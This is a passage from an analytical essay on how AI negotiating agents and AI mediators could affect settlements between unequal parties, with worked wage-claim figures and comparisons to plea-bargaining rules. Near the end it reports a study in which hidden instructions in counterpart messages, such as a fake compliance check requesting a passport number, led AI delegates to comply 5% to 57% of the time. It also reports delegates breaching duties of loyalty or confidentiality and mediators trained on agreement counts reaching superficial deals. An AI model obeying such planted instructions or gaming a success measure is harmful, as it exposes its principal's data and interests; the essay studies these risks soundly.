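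The argument about access to software looks weaker now than when Eidenmüller wrote in 2024, since the agents in both of Anthropic's markets ran on general-purpose models rather than custom negotiation software. The argument about data has held up better, because a worker who uses the same model as her employer still lacks the employer's records of what earlier workers accepted.

#### Rights and wealth still matter

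Krier acknowledges that even when a deal costs almost nothing to negotiate, a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs the money now. Krier concludes that who starts with which rights is a choice for law and politics, and that agents can only make those rights explicit and easier to renegotiate. He also assumes that courts will enforce the resulting deals. But in Mexico City, many workers could not collect even after winning in court, and an agent that settles disputes faster would not fix that.

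Shahidi and colleagues leave open who will gain. They think competition could make agents cheap, because software costs almost nothing to copy. But agents may perform better with more computing power, which would let users with more at stake pay for a better result. A company facing 1,000 wage claims of $10,000 each has $10 million at stake, so it can justify spending much more on computing than any one worker can. Shahidi and colleagues expect the returns to extra computing power to diminish eventually, which would limit this advantage.

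It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent the user brings from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The borrowed agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer users toward choices that serve the platform. An employer could offer a similar service, such as an assistant on the staff website that helps workers resolve pay disputes, but workers who used it would still have no agent representing their own interests.

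### Cheaper lawsuits or better bargaining?

Much of the disagreement is about which part of the bargain AI changes. The cheap legal services Krier describes would mainly improve the worker's fallback. The better-informed company Eidenmüller describes would mainly gain bargaining weight, at least until it started changing the fallbacks too. The table uses illustrative figures to show how each change would affect the wage claim.

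| What AI changes | Worker's fallback | Employer's loss without a deal | Worker's bargaining weight | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 | $6,500 |
| Her cost of suing falls from $3,000 to $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 | $7,500 |
| The employer's cost of defence falls from $2,000 to $500 | $3,000 | $8,500 | 0.5 | $5,750 |
| Both costs fall | $5,000 | $8,500 | 0.5 | $6,750 |
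| The employer gets a better delegate | $3,000 | $10,000 | 0.3 | $5,100 |
| Both costs fall and the employer gets a better delegate | $5,000 | $8,500 | 0.3 | $6,050 |

A better delegate for the employer costs the worker $1,400 when lawsuits are expensive, but only $700 when they are cheap for both sides. Cheaper lawsuits narrow the settlement range, so there is less for the better negotiator to win. If lawsuits cost nothing and only the year's wait remained, the worker's fallback would be $6,000 and the employer's loss would be $8,000. Even with a bargaining weight of 0.1, she would get $6,200, close to what she now gets as an equal.

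Cheaper bargaining alone doesn't have this effect. If AI takes over the haggling but a lawsuit still costs the worker $3,000, her fallback stays the same. Her agent can help only by increasing her bargaining weight, which depends on how it compares with the employer's agent. An agent that can negotiate for months has an advantage over a busy manager, but much less of one over another tireless agent, and in both cases the worker still has to pay rent during the negotiation.

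People whose claims are now too small to pursue would benefit most. The worker who is owed $4,000 would currently lose $600 by suing. If AI cut her cost of suing to $1,000, a lawsuit would be worth 0.75 × $3,200 − $1,000 = $1,400 to her. Her threat to sue would become believable, and the employer would face a loss of $5,200 ($3,200 in expected damages and $2,000 for its defence). The midpoint between $1,400 and $5,200 is $3,300, slightly more than the merits value of $3,200. An agent that made only negotiation cheaper would get her nothing, because the employer could keep ignoring her.

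This is the best case for the optimists, but it assumes that courts can handle the new lawsuits. Shahidi and colleagues warn that easily produced AI-written job applications can flood employers and make it harder to find the right candidate. Lawsuits could overload courts in a similar way. Suppose the worker with the $10,000 claim can sue for $1,000, but so many others do the same that a judgment takes two years instead of one. If the second year cuts the award's value to her by another quarter, her fallback is 0.75 × 0.75 × $8,000 − $1,000 = $3,500. With equal weights and the employer's original costs, she would settle for $6,750, losing three quarters of what she gained from cheaper legal help.

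Krier's coalitions could also lower the cost of each claim, because 100 workers who lost wages to the same unlawful practice can share the cost of proving it. A joint lawsuit might cost each of them $500, which would raise the worker's fallback to $5,500. But the employer would also prepare only one defence. If that cut its cost to $500 per worker, its loss would fall to $8,500 and the settlement would be $7,000. The worker would then gain $500, compared with $1,250 if the employer's costs stayed the same. This calculation assumes that the employer can't break up the group by offering some members a better deal.

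### When only the stronger side has the software

Neither Krier nor Eidenmüller tests these predictions against what individual claimants receive. The closest evidence comes from large organisations that have used software in their dealings with suppliers, injured people and borrowers.

#### Walmart's suppliers

Walmart's chatbot, from the Californian company Pactum, handled only a tiny fraction of the retailer's more than 100,000 supplier contracts. The existing terms let Walmart end these contracts immediately and without cause. According to Eidenmüller, the chatbot asked for a discount for early payment, or for more time to pay. In return, it offered suppliers 30, 60 or 90 days' notice of termination, and offered some of them a chance to sell more products at lower prices. Suppliers chose from set options and could not suggest their own.

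Walmart reported that it saved an average of 1.5% on the spending covered by the talks and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Eidenmüller calls the savings limited, and it doesn't look like Walmart took nearly everything. But for a supplier with a 5% profit margin, a 1.5% price cut takes 30% of its profit.

Suppliers had reason to make concessions for a longer notice period because, without a deal, they could still lose their contracts overnight. Walmart could therefore gain concessions by removing a weakness that its own contract terms had created. Both sides may still have preferred the new terms to the old ones. The suppliers had no legal right to a longer notice period, so this was a dispute about future interests. The figures don't show whether any supplier received less than it was entitled to, or whether a human buyer from Walmart would have got more.

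#### Injury claims

Injury claims valued with Colossus, a program American insurers have used for decades, are closer to a dispute about rights. Someone injured by a careless driver is legally entitled to compensation, and the driver's insurer usually pays it. The insurer's claims handler enters the injuries and treatment, and the program calculates a settlement range. Each insurer adjusts, or "tunes", the program with figures from its own past claims.

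In 2010 Allstate, one of the largest American insurers, agreed to pay $10 million to end an investigation by insurance regulators from 45 states. The regulators criticised how Allstate had tuned and supervised Colossus but did not establish that the company had systematically underpaid people, so the case is better evidence of weak oversight than of unfair settlements.

It also illustrates a risk for newer systems that learn from past settlements. Suppose an insurer has paid an average of $20,000 for an injury and tunes its software to offer 10% less, or $18,000. Most claimants accept because they don't know the average and can't afford to sue. If the insurer retunes the software the same way on the new settlements, the offer drops to $16,200 in the second round and $14,580 in the third. Each offer is only 10% below the recent average, but the total keeps falling even though the injury and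 the law haven't changed. An evaluator that the claimant consulted would also undervalue the claim if it had learned from the same settlements.

#### Debt collection

In debt collection, the stronger side is usually also entitled to the money, since the borrower owes it. Choi and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, in part by randomly assigning them to AI or human callers. The AI callers were substantially less effective at getting people to pay. When human callers took over from the AI six days after the missed payment, they closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less of the original amount. The researchers think one reason may be that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

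The debt and the borrower's alternatives did not depend on who made the call, so the difference must come from the call itself. The result suggests that automation does not always make the side that uses it a tougher bargainer. A lender might still choose AI callers because they cost less, and more persuasive models may have closed the gap since. The same persuasion that moves a borrower closer to paying what she owes could, in the wage dispute, move a worker further from getting what her employer owes her.

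### Clients who consult a chatbot

Weaker parties have also started to use AI on their own. In November 2026, Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reported complaints from some lawyers that cases are harder to settle when clients consult AI. The lawyers said these clients come to settlement talks with unrealistic expectations, bring up inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and second-guess their lawyers' advice more often.

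A worker who expects too much can hurt herself, but she can also gain. Suppose a chatbot convinces her that a court would certainly award her $12,000. She would then value a trial at 0.75 × $12,000 − $3,000 = $6,000, twice what it is worth to her. If the employer sees that she will refuse less than $6,000, and they split the remaining range equally, her mistake raises the settlement to $8,000, the merits value.

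If the chatbot led her to expect $18,000, she would value the trial at $10,500. The employer would rather go to court than pay that much, so they would not settle, and she would be left with a trial actually worth $3,000, which is less than even a bad settlement would give her. Inflated expectations can therefore help her as a better fallback would, but only if they are moderate enough to allow a deal and the employer believes she holds them.

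The lawyers' complaints are also hard to interpret without knowing what the clients turned down. A client who refuses $3,500 after learning that her claim has a merits value of $8,000 is harder to settle with, but not unrealistic. Some lawyers have their own reasons to want a quick settlement, so a client who questions their advice may be right. Lawyers' reports don't show which clients had good reason to resist and which relied on invented cases.

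Information from software need not hinder settlement. In Mexico City's labour court, the predictions made settlements more common among workers who received them in person. Unlike a chatbot's advice, those predictions came from thousands of similar cases, and both sides could see them. A worker who asks a chatbot in private gets a figure that her employer has no reason to trust, and the employer may have a different figure from its own software.

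## Does a neutral AI mediator protect the weaker party?

If the worker and her employer each spoke in confidence to the same AI mediator, she could avoid a contest between two unequal delegates.

Confidentiality makes it easier to find trades. Suppose the worker would give up $500 to be paid this week, and the employer can easily pay at once. If her delegate told the employer's delegate this, the employer would learn that she is short of cash and might offer less. She can tell a mediator without the employer finding out.

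What she says in confidence can still affect the mediator's proposal. Suppose she truthfully tells the mediator that she would accept as little as $3,000, and the employer falsely claims that it would pay no more than $5,000. A mediator that splits the difference will propose $4,000. The employer never learns her limit, but it pays $2,500 less than it would if both had been honest.

### The objection to neutrality

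In the 1990s the law professor Leonard Riskin distinguished two styles of mediation. A facilitative mediator helps the parties explain what they want and work out their own terms, without giving an opinion on who would win in court. An evaluative mediator assesses both sides' cases, predicts what a court would do, and may recommend terms. In the wage dispute, a facilitative mediator would ask what the worker needs and what the employer can offer. An evaluative mediator would tell them the claim has a merits value of $8,000.

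Critics have long objected that neutrality between unequal parties preserves the inequality. In 1981 the planning scholar Lawrence Susskind argued that mediators in environmental disputes should take some responsibility for the fairness of the agreements. The wage claim shows why equal treatment may not be enough. If both sides are honest about their limits, a mediator that splits the difference between them proposes $6,500, the same as Nash's solution. The mediator treats both limits the same way, but its proposal still drops if the worker becomes more desperate.

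Joseph Stulberg replied to Susskind that someone with a stake in the outcome could not serve as a mediator, because the parties would have less reason to trust them. Other defenders of neutrality add that the parties should decide the settlement, and may want something other than what the law entitles them to. For example, the worker might prefer $6,000 and a good reference to $8,000 and a hostile former employer.

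That reply is convincing if she knows what she is giving up. A worker who believes her claim is worth only $4,000 has not chosen a reference over $2,000. An evaluative mediator could tell her the merits value and leave the decision to her. But knowing the figure does not improve her fallback, so an employer that already knew it could keep offering $6,500. The information would help most if one side had misjudged the case, or if the employer cared about paying what it owed, as many of the students in Gächter and Riedl's experiment cared about each other's claims.

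### What the experiments measured

Four recent projects tested AI mediators. Yang and Nyarko used one to revise the terms of a domain sale after two people had agreed on a deal. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) placed one in a heated dispute over a basketball jersey. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* introduced AgentMediation, a simulator in which AI agents play both the parties and the mediator. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested mediators on simulated parties.

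| Experiment | Parties | Agreement | Satisfaction | Joint gains | Whether the terms matched the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain sale | Two people | Yes | Yes | Inferred from both sides accepting | No |
| Jersey dispute | One person and one AI agent | Yes | No, but expressed emotion | Yes | No |
| AgentMediation | AI agents | Yes | Yes, simulated | No | Legal citations, and relative legality in 20 cases |
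| ProMediConv | AI agents | Yes | No, but changes in attitude | No | No |

#### Mediation after the deal

Most pairs in the domain sale accepted the mediator's revised deal. An older web-based system called Inspire did much worse. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it using Inspire. That system relied on numerical preferences users entered before the talks, and users had to reopen the negotiation themselves. Yang and Nyarko's mediator, which ran on GPT-4.1, needed only a three-minute interview with each person and drafted the new terms itself.

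It also helps that people are more open once the price is fixed. In a procurement experiment that Yang and Nyarko describe, winning suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location 94% of the time after the auction, compared with 42% for bidders who had to decide before it.

But a mediator that joins after the deal is made can do little to correct a bad price. If the worker has already settled for $3,500, the employer can keep that deal by refusing any replacement, so it has no financial reason to agree to pay $8,000. A mediator that joins earlier could still affect the price, but both sides then have more reason to hide or distort what they know.

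#### Mediation during a dispute

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people to play an online seller. GPT-4o always played the buyer, who believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey. The seller believed the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, people recruited online mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The mediators could see how much each side cared about the refund, the two reviews and an apology.

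The talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference between the mediators was that the AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. When the two sides had very different priorities, and so more to gain from trading, joint gains tended to be larger with the AI than with a human mediator, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The human mediators were novices, so the experiment does not show how the AI would compare with a professional.

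The scores did not depend on who was right about the jersey. A buyer who received the wrong item has a much better claim to a refund than one who misread the listing, but a full refund earned the same number of points in either case. Hale and Gratch suggest that AI mediators may lean toward the evaluative style because they propose solutions, but Riskin's term also covers predicting a ruling. A mediator can propose a partial refund in return for a new review if it knows only what the parties want, but to predict a ruling it has to know the law and work out what happened.

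The AI mediator also reduced negative emotion in the seller's messages. After it spoke, the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators had no significant effect. GPT-4.1 assigned these scores, and its scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness.

Calm can help people reach a deal, but it isn't always good for the weaker party. In 1991 the law professor Trina Grillo warned that mediators in custody disputes who discourage anger may silence women who have good reason to be angry. A calmer worker might bargain better, or she might drop a complaint she is entitled to press. Hale and Gratch's results don't show which.

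#### Giving the mediator access to the law

AgentMediation comes closest to testing whether an AI mediator can identify what the parties are entitled to. It is based on 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court, for which human experts listed the relevant statutory provisions. In some runs, the mediator could look up the law with a search tool.

With the default model, DeepSeek-V3, the mediator cited 30% of the experts' provisions without the search tool and 36% when the tool returned ten results. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 6% to 19%. Even the best mediator missed almost two thirds of the relevant law. The researchers did not report whether better citations led to different terms, which is what would matter to the worker.

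Legal experts also compared 20 of the simulated mediations with versions that other experts had written for the same disputes. They judged the solutions equally lawful in 19 cases and preferred the human version in one. This is encouraging, but a lawful settlement can still give someone much less than her claim is worth on the merits.

The simulated parties' instructions strongly affected the results. When every party was told to put the others' interests first, 97% of the mediations succeeded, and the estimated risk of a lawsuit was lower than under any other strategy. But satisfaction averaged only 53 out of 100, compared with 59 when everyone was told to compromise. A mediator judged on agreements and avoided lawsuits would therefore look very successful when people give in.

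#### Training a mediator to close disputes

Wei and colleagues reconstructed 972 mediations from Chinese casebooks and identified 11 strategies. One combines legal rules with moral appeals. Another, "strategic ambiguity", plays down minor disagreements, for example by telling a young couple not to dwell on who is right. That may be wise in a household quarrel, but the worker would lose out if her employer treated the unpaid hours as a minor disagreement.

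The researchers also trained their own mediator, ProMediAgent. They trained it first on these cases, then rewarded it when another model judged that a dispute had improved or ended. It resolved 91% of the test disputes, compared with 69% before training. Two models built for legal work resolved only 54% to 66%, even though they could find relevant provisions when prompted to use them. Wei and colleagues attribute the lower rates to generic and irrelevant replies, so this result doesn't show that legal knowledge hinders mediation. But the success rate doesn't measure whether a mediator got the law right.

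Counting agreements can also reward a mediator for stopping too early. Wei and colleagues found that AI mediators sometimes reached superficial agreements that left some claims unaddressed. Their measure, which tracks how each party's attitude changes during the talks, gave one such deal a lower score than a slower, more thorough one. This measure is better than counting agreements, but an underpaid worker can become more cooperative without getting any more of her wages.

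### Dividing things by preference

Mediators had formal procedures for proposing terms long before they had language models. One of the best known is Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor developed in the 1990s to divide property or issues between two parties. According to NYU's online guide, *Adjusted Winner*, each party secretly divides 100 points among the items based on how much it wants them. Each item goes first to whoever gave it more points. Whoever is ahead then hands over items, or parts of them, until both have the same total, starting with the item on which the two parties' points are closest in proportion.

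Suppose a divorcing couple owns a house worth $240,000 and a pension worth $360,000, and a court would give each spouse half of the total.

| Item | Market value | Wife's points | Husband's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | $240,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Pension | $360,000 | 40 | 60 |

The wife gets the house and the husband gets the pension. Each has 60 points, so no transfer is necessary. But she gets $240,000, $60,000 less than a court would give her.

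Now suppose she urgently needs a home for the children and puts 80 points on the house and 20 on the pension. The house alone gives her 80 points, while her husband still has 60. She has to hand over a share p of the house so that

80 − 80p = 60 + 40p,

which gives p = 1/6. Each of them ends up with about 67 points, but she now has only $200,000 and he has $400,000. Her urgent need has cost her $40,000. (Since it is awkward to split a house, Bredereck, Briman and colleagues, in *Adjusted Winner*, propose selling some items instead.)

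*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) lists three attractive properties of the result when both spouses report their preferences honestly. Neither spouse would rather have the other's share, both get the same number of points, and no other division would make one better off without making the other worse off. All three properties concern what the spouses want, and the procedure does not take into account what a court would give them.

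The law can still affect the result indirectly. According to NYU's guide, lawyers and courts have to decide what counts as marital property before a couple can divide it. But the guide also applies the procedure to a hypothetical divorce in which the wife cares most about custody of their son and the husband cares most about alimony. She gets sole custody, alimony is settled on his terms, and he keeps 60% of the house. Each receives 69 points. A court would normally base custody on the child's interests and would not make her give up alimony in exchange.

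Adjusted Winner is also vulnerable to a party that knows what the other wants. In another of the guide's examples, Carol wants a Matisse three times as much as a Picasso, and Bob has the opposite preference. If both are honest, each gets 75 points. If Carol knows Bob's points and pretends to care mostly about the Picasso, she gets the Matisse and a third of the Picasso. Her share is worth about 83 points by her true preferences, while Bob gets 50. NYU considers this a minor practical problem because people rarely know each other's exact points, and an honest party always gets at least half of its own points. That reassurance is weaker when one side is a company with records of thousands of earlier disputes.

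### Adding legal shares to the procedure

Australian researchers faced the same conflict between preferences and rights when they built software for divorce mediators. *Artificial Intelligence and Online Dispute Resolution*, by Lodder and Zeleznikow, describes an early program called DEUS that calculated how far apart the litigants' goals were. The parties had a settlement when the gap reached zero, whatever the terms.

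Bellucci and Zeleznikow (2005), in *Developing negotiation decision support systems that support mediators*, presented a more active program, Family_Winner. It allocates the disputed items one at a time and adjusts the parties' preferences as it goes, so someone who loses one item can receive another as compensation. Legal-aid lawyers who evaluated it liked the suggested trades but objected that the program did not account for justice. For example, a parent could trade away something the children needed.

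The researchers responded with Family_Mediator, which considered fairness as well as the parties' interests. A later program, AssetDivider, has a human mediator enter the market value of each item and the percentage of the total that each spouse should receive. The spouses' preferences then mainly affect who gets which items.

The table shows how much the wife in the example would receive under Adjusted Winner and under a procedure that fixes the legal shares first.

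| Procedure | Starting case | A court would give her 60% | She urgently needs the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Winner | $240,000 | $240,000 | $200,000 |
| Legal shares first, then preferences | $300,000 | $360,000 | $300,000 |

With the legal shares fixed at half each, the wife could take the house and $60,000 of the pension. If she needed the house urgently, she would get about 83 of her own points and her husband 50 of his. They would no longer be equally satisfied, but each would have their legal share, and her need for a home would not reduce hers.

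Any mistake in the shares carries over to the division, as with the bargaining rules that take claims as an input. The parties must also accept the result, and the husband may hold out for more if he can afford a trial and she can't.

These programs had limited success in practice. Relationships Australia, a large provider of family support services, worked with Victoria University on an online platform that used Family_Winner's design. According to ABDC's *Victoria University Business School*, the platform did not launch as planned, but the work greatly improved the provider's telephone service.

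### Mediating the choice of agents

If the parties do use delegates, a mediator could step in before the bargaining starts. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that choosing an agent is a strategic decision, because an agent's performance depends on which agent the other side uses. If each party chooses what is best for itself, both may end up worse off. A mediator, such as the platform that hosts the negotiation, could prevent this by limiting the available models, recommending a pair of them or paying people to follow its recommendation.

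They tested the idea on existing data from bargaining between 13 language models. If two parties each chose a model to suit themselves, their combined payoff would be about 0.073. Limiting them to a selection of Google's Gemini models would raise it by 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for following the advice, would raise it by 30%, though the vouchers would cost about a third of that gain.

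A higher total payoff can still leave one side with less. In another of their examples, one party can use a tool that looks up market prices, which improves its bargaining position. Without a mediator, each party gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party that used the tool drops to 3.85 while the other rises to 4.62. If the tool's user were a worker checking what similar claims are worth, the ban would increase the total but leave her with less.

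A mediator could instead aim for equality. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest a fairness objective that penalises the difference between the two parties' payoffs. By that measure alone, a deal in which neither side gains anything is as good as one in which both gain equally. Neither payoff depends on what the parties are owed.

A rule requiring both sides to use the same model would help the worker more directly. If the employer's better delegate had reduced her bargaining weight to 0.3 and the rule restored it to 0.5, her expected settlement would rise from $5,100 to $6,500. She would still get less than the merits value of $8,000, because the rule would not change either side's fallback.

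The employer would have reason to object, since it would pay $1,400 more. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a party with an advantage may consider such mediation unfair, and they suggest, as one remedy, requiring that mediation leave nobody worse off. But when the parties disagree only about a sum of money, the employer loses every dollar the worker gains, so the mediator could not raise her settlement under that requirement.

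## Which plea-bargaining safeguards would carry over to AI-run settlements?

If the employer will not agree to a process that makes it pay more, the worker needs rules that bind both sides. Courts and legislatures have made such rules for guilty pleas and for civil settlements between unequal parties.

In February 2023 a task force of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for American lawyers, proposed 14 principles for plea bargaining. The task force included prosecutors, defence lawyers and academics, according to *ABA Adopts the 14 Principles on Plea Bargaining* (2023), and the ABA adopted the principles that August. One co-chair was Lucian Dervan, who had run the cheating experiment on false guilty pleas. When he introduced the principles, he noted that 98% of federal criminal cases end with a plea, according to ABA Journal's *Plea bargaining principles will create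 a more 'fair and just system'* (2023). The principles are non-binding recommendations. The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA), which represents prosecutors, objected in its *Response to the American Bar Association's 2023 Plea Bargain Task Force Report* (2023) that the task force had not accurately described what happens in American courts.

### The judge's questions

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge must question a defendant in person and in open court before accepting her guilty plea. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pleas—Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 11*, the judge must establish that she understands the charge, the maximum penalty and the rights she is giving up, and that her plea does not result from force, threats, or promises "apart from a plea agreement". The judge must also find a factual basis for the plea, meaning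 some evidence that she committed the crime. In *McCarthy v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the questioning helps the judge decide whether the plea is voluntary and creates a record of the relevant facts.

The judge's question about promises excludes those in the plea agreement, which are the main source of pressure. A defendant who accepts 6 months because she fears 60 months can truthfully answer that nobody promised her anything else. The factual-basis check can also fail if nobody has tested the evidence. In Harris County, 71 people pleaded guilty to drug offences and were convicted before laboratories found that the supposed drugs were legal. A laboratory report before the plea would have prevented these convictions, whatever the defendants told the judge.

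Software could run both checks on a wage settlement. It could ask the worker whether she knows she can refuse, what a court might award her and who pays for the mediator. It could also recalculate what she is owed from her hours and pay rate. The questions would often fail for the same reason as in court, because someone with overdue rent will give whatever answers release the money. Her delegate might even answer for her. The recalculation is more promising because her need for cash does not affect the result, but it would still fail if the employer had altered the time records.

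### Competent counsel

In two 2012 cases, the Supreme Court held that the right to competent counsel covers plea offers that a defendant never accepts. In *Missouri v. Frye*, a lawyer failed to tell Galin Frye about two offers, one of which included a recommended 90-day sentence. Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and got three years. The Court held that defence lawyers must tell their clients about formal offers.

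In *Lafler v. Cooper*, Anthony Cooper, who had shot a woman, rejected a plea offer of 51 to 85 months in prison after his lawyer wrongly told him that the prosecution could not prove intent to murder because the shots hit her below the waist. He was convicted and sentenced to 185 to 360 months. The Supreme Court held that the state should offer him the deal again, and left it to the trial judge to decide what sentence to impose if he accepted.

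Public defenders in Philadelphia reduced murder defendants' expected time in prison by about a quarter, compared with appointed private lawyers. Evidence from civil cases is more mixed. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, studied 129 eviction cases in a Massachusetts district court. They randomly chose which tenants to offer full representation by a legal-aid lawyer. The others got limited help, such as guidance on filling in court forms. About two thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. Using limited financial data, the researchers estimated that tenants offered full representation gained payments or rent waivers worth 9.4 months' rent on average, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

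The same researchers ran a similar experiment in a Massachusetts housing court and found no statistically significant benefit from full representation. The programmes differed in how they chose clients and how aggressively their lawyers litigated, so it isn't clear why only one worked. Neither experiment established which tenants had a legal right to stay. But the first shows that a capable representative can greatly improve results for people who already have some help.

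A chatbot that explains forms resembles the limited help, while full representation would require a delegate that demands records, raises defences and prepares the case for trial. Current delegates may not be reliable enough for this. Liu tested 17 AI models as delegates, and they reached the right outcome without breaching their duties of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality in 6% to 75% of negotiations. A simple rule-following program did so in 92%, so the task was feasible, although the program's designer knew how the test worked. All 17 models had freely downloadable weights, so the results do not cover the strongest commercial models.

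Cooper's remedy would also be harder to apply to a private dispute. If the worker's delegate foolishly rejected $6,500, the employer could fairly object to reviving an offer that someone else's software had turned down. It would make more sense for the delegate's supplier to compensate the worker. She would have to prove that a competent delegate would have done better, but this would be easier to prove than with a lawyer, because an expert could re-run the recorded negotiation with another delegate from the point where the offer arrived.

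### Early disclosure

Surveys in North Carolina and Virginia suggest that open-file rules give defendants much more evidence before they plead, though no one has shown that fewer innocent people plead guilty as a result. The ABA's principles include disclosure before a plea and time to review the material. Since 2020, New York has generally required prosecutors to disclose their evidence at least three days before certain early felony offers expire and at least seven days before other plea offers do.

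The equivalent rule for the wage claim would require the employer to hand over its payroll and time records before either side makes an offer. Some objections to early disclosure in criminal cases are weaker here, because disclosing payroll records rarely endangers witnesses and software can search thousands of pages cheaply. The employer would still need to protect other workers' personal data.

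The rule should cover evidence about the debt but not evidence about what each side would accept. A time sheet helps move the settlement toward the merits value, while a message revealing the worker's overdue rent moves it toward her fallback. In Liu's simulation, the rule-following delegate normally captured 70% of the gain that a faithful agent could obtain, but it captured none when it added one sentence stating its principal's limit. Liu had programmed the other side to exploit such disclosures fully, so this is close to a worst case.

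More communication between delegates also creates more chances for manipulation. Liu put hidden instructions in some of the other side's messages, such as a fake compliance check requesting a passport number. Depending on the model, delegates followed them 5% to 57% of the time. An employer could hide similar instructions in a large payroll file, so a worker's delegate should treat anything in the file as evidence, not as instructions.

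### A limit on the discount

In England and Wales, sentencing guidelines limit the reduction for a guilty plea to one third. Defendants get the full third only if they plead guilty at the first stage of the proceedings, and the reduction falls to one tenth by the first day of the trial.

If the sentence after a trial would be 60 months, the lowest offer under this limit is 40 months. The innocent defendant with a 20% risk of conviction expects 12 months from a trial, so she refuses. The guilty defendant with an 80% risk expects 48 months and accepts. Leaving aside the wait for trial and attitudes to risk, a one-third discount is better than a trial only for someone whose risk of conviction exceeds two thirds. Brian Leveson recommended raising the maximum discount to 40% in his 2025 review of the criminal courts. That would allow an offer of 36 months, which the innocent defendant would still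 refuse.

The limit separates innocent people from guilty ones only if their chances of conviction at trial differ. An innocent defendant with an 80% risk of conviction would take the 40 months, and a guilty one with a 50% risk would go to trial. The limit also does little for people jailed before trial. A prosecutor could offer 20 days to the woman who faced a 60-day wait and a 30-day sentence, so pleading guilty would still get her home 40 days sooner.

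A prosecutor can also get around the limit on discounts by changing the charge. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions in England, charged Jo Hamilton with stealing about £36,000 from the branch she ran. It dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 other branch operators, in cases that had depended on unreliable accounting software.

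Reason's *Rampant Plea Bargaining Is a Raw Deal for Defendants* quotes the ABA task force's recommendation that, after a careful first decision, prosecutors should amend charges only for "material changes in the available proof or in the interests of justice". This rule would probably have stopped Paul Hayes's prosecutor from seeking a life sentence over an $88 cheque. In a private dispute, a similar rule could bar a company from worsening the other side's alternative to settling during the talks, for example by suspending a seller's account, unless the company showed that it would have done so anyway.

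### A floor under the wage settlement

In a wage dispute, the counterpart of plea bargaining's maximum discount is a minimum payment. If a rule barred any settlement below 80% of the merits value, the range of permitted settlements would shrink from $3,000–$10,000 to $6,400–$10,000. The rule would allow the $6,500 that equally strong bargainers would agree on, but not the $5,100 that the worker would get with a bargaining weight of 0.3.

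The employer would still rather pay $6,400 than lose $10,000 without a deal, so the blocked settlement should rise to the floor. In the table, any payment below the floor rises to it.

| Worker's weight and rule | Starting case | Employer owes $12,000, fallbacks fixed | Worker's fallback drops to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, no floor | $6,500 | $6,500 | $5,500 |
| 0.5, floor | $6,500 | $7,680 | $6,400 |
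| 0.3, no floor | $5,100 | $5,100 | $3,700 |
| 0.3, floor | $6,400 | $7,680 | $6,400 |

With a weight of 0.3, the floor sets the payment in every column, so the payment passes both halves of the tracking test. The floor greatly reduces what the worker loses by bargaining badly, but she still gets $1,600 less than the merits value.

#### Who sets the merits value?

All of this depends on the $8,000 figure. If an assessor put the worker's chance of winning at 60% instead of 80%, the merits value would be $6,000, the floor would be $4,800, and the $5,100 settlement would pass.

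Neither party should choose the assessor alone, since an employer's software may undervalue the claim and a worker's chatbot may overvalue it. Letting each side use its own estimate can also prevent a deal. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) proves that two agents with the same fairness rule can fail to trade if they estimate the value differently. Suppose both delegates must settle at 80% of the merits value. The worker's delegate puts the value at $8,000 and refuses anything below $6,400. The employer's delegate puts it at $6,000 and refuses to pay more than $4,800. The parties go to court, even though the employer estimates that a trial would cost it $8,000.

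A shared assessor would solve this problem but could be wrong about many cases at once, as the Post Office's software was. It should estimate what a court would award rather than what similar workers accepted, so it needs a supply of court rulings. The first of the ABA task force's principles, which Rutgers Law School reproduces, is about the need for an active docket of criminal trials. AI-run settlements would create a similar need, because if almost every wage dispute settled, the assessor would have few recent judgments to learn from and nobody could easily check its estimates.

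#### Which deals would a floor prevent?

A floor can hurt workers whose employers are unlikely to pay what a court orders. If the employer could avoid half of any judgment, its expected loss without a deal would be $6,000, which is below the floor. A trial would be worth nothing to the worker (0.75 × $4,000 − $3,000). Without the floor, they might have settled at $3,000 if the employer still believed she would sue, but with it she gets no settlement.

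An honest disagreement can have the same effect. An employer that puts her chance of winning at 40% expects to lose $6,000 in court, so it would also refuse to pay $6,400.

For the $4,000 claim that is too small to take to court, the floor would be $2,560. The floor would not make the employer pay anything, because the worker cannot credibly threaten to sue, but it might block a goodwill payment of $1,000. The worker who wants $6,000 and a good reference could not settle on those terms unless someone assigned the reference a dollar value.

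These cases are a reason to let workers accept less than the floor after independent advice. But an easy exception would defeat the floor's purpose, because an employer could put a waiver in every agreement.

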